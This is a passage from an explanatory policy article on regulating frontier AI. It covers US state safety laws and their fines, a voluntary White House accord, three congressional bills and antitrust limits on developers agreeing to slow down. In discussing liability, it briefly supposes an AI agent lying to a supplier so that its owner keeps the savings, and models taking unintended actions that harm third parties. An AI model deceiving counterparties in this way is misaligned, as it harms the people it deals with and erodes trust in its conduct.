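| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a company at that threshold gained an extra week's revenue by ignoring its framework and releasing a model a week earlier, it would earn almost $10 million, so the fine alone wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

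The published frameworks could have a larger effect through other laws, because a company that describes its safety tests in public and then skips them may have deceived its customers. In New Mexico, the jury based the number of violations on how many minors had used Meta's platforms because they lacked proper information about the risks, so even a few misleading claims could be expensive if many people relied on them. But this liability also gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can.

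California's law has been in force for less than a year and the other two haven't started, so there is little evidence of whether they change how developers behave. The long, legalistic risk reports that large platforms publish in Europe suggest that companies may produce the required documents without changing much in practice. The Illinois audits could work better if the auditors examine records and run their own tests. If they only check whether a developer followed its own framework, developers with vague frameworks will pass most easily.

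These laws also focus on catastrophes, and California's would not cover a chatbot that harms people one conversation at a time. New York's law exempts smaller developers, so it is unlikely to protect incumbents by burdening newcomers with paperwork, but it would not cover a dangerous model built by a small company.

### The White House accord and bills in Congress

A rule that covers all the leading developers can make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because each developer knows its rivals must take the same precautions. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an attempt at this. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December,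 according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Auditors could help rival companies trust one another if the auditors report publicly, or to a government that acts on their findings. But the accord is voluntary, and Americans for Responsible Innovation says that AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. A company that quietly breaks the new accord would face no legal penalty, though it might lose the government's goodwill.

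Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which was law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This liability would address harms that the market doesn't correct, as when an agent lies to a supplier and the agent's owner keeps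 the savings.

The power to block models already appears to change how companies behave. After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, the company trained a new safeguard, and OpenAI limited its next release when officials asked. The episode also shows the danger of giving officials this power without a clear test for when to use it. A law that stated the test, gave companies a right of appeal and required officials to publish their reasons would be an improvement.

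Approval rules can also protect incumbents. If an evaluation costs $20 million, that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion and 20% for one that brings in $100 million. The government could reduce this advantage by paying for evaluations or by requiring them only for the most capable models. The rules could also come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, whereas Amodei worried in September about a disaster within six to twelve months.

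An American law would also leave foreign developers free to continue at full speed. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote it during its G20 presidency in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach the developers that matter most. But the compact is only a proposal, and principles without inspections or penalties would not change developers' incentives. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain may wait for others before it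 binds its own companies.

### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

Companies could try to act sooner by making an agreement among themselves. But a promise between competitors to delay their products could well break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a trade association could not make an exception because it thought competition dangerous.

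The law has good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial. If the accusation was right, the agreement delayed technology that would have protected the public, and it saved each company the expense of keeping up with the others. AI developers might similarly use an agreement presented as a safety measure to avoid spending money on better safeguards.

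Developers can still slow down legally in several ways. Each can delay its own models without an agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026, though neither can be sure how long the other will wait. They can lobby together for a law that binds all of them, since antitrust law generally allows joint petitions to the government. They can also write technical standards for testing together, if the standards are open to newcomers and each company remains free to set its own prices and plans.

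Congress could also exempt some cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law. An exemption for sharing incident reports and methods for detecting dangerous behaviour would be fairly easy to design, because customers lose little from that kind of cooperation. An exemption for agreeing to slow down is harder to design, because the companies would have to agree on when to train or release their most valuable products. A government agency could reduce the risk of abuse by approving each delay in advance, limiting it to a fixed period and ending it if the companies didn't use the time for safety work.
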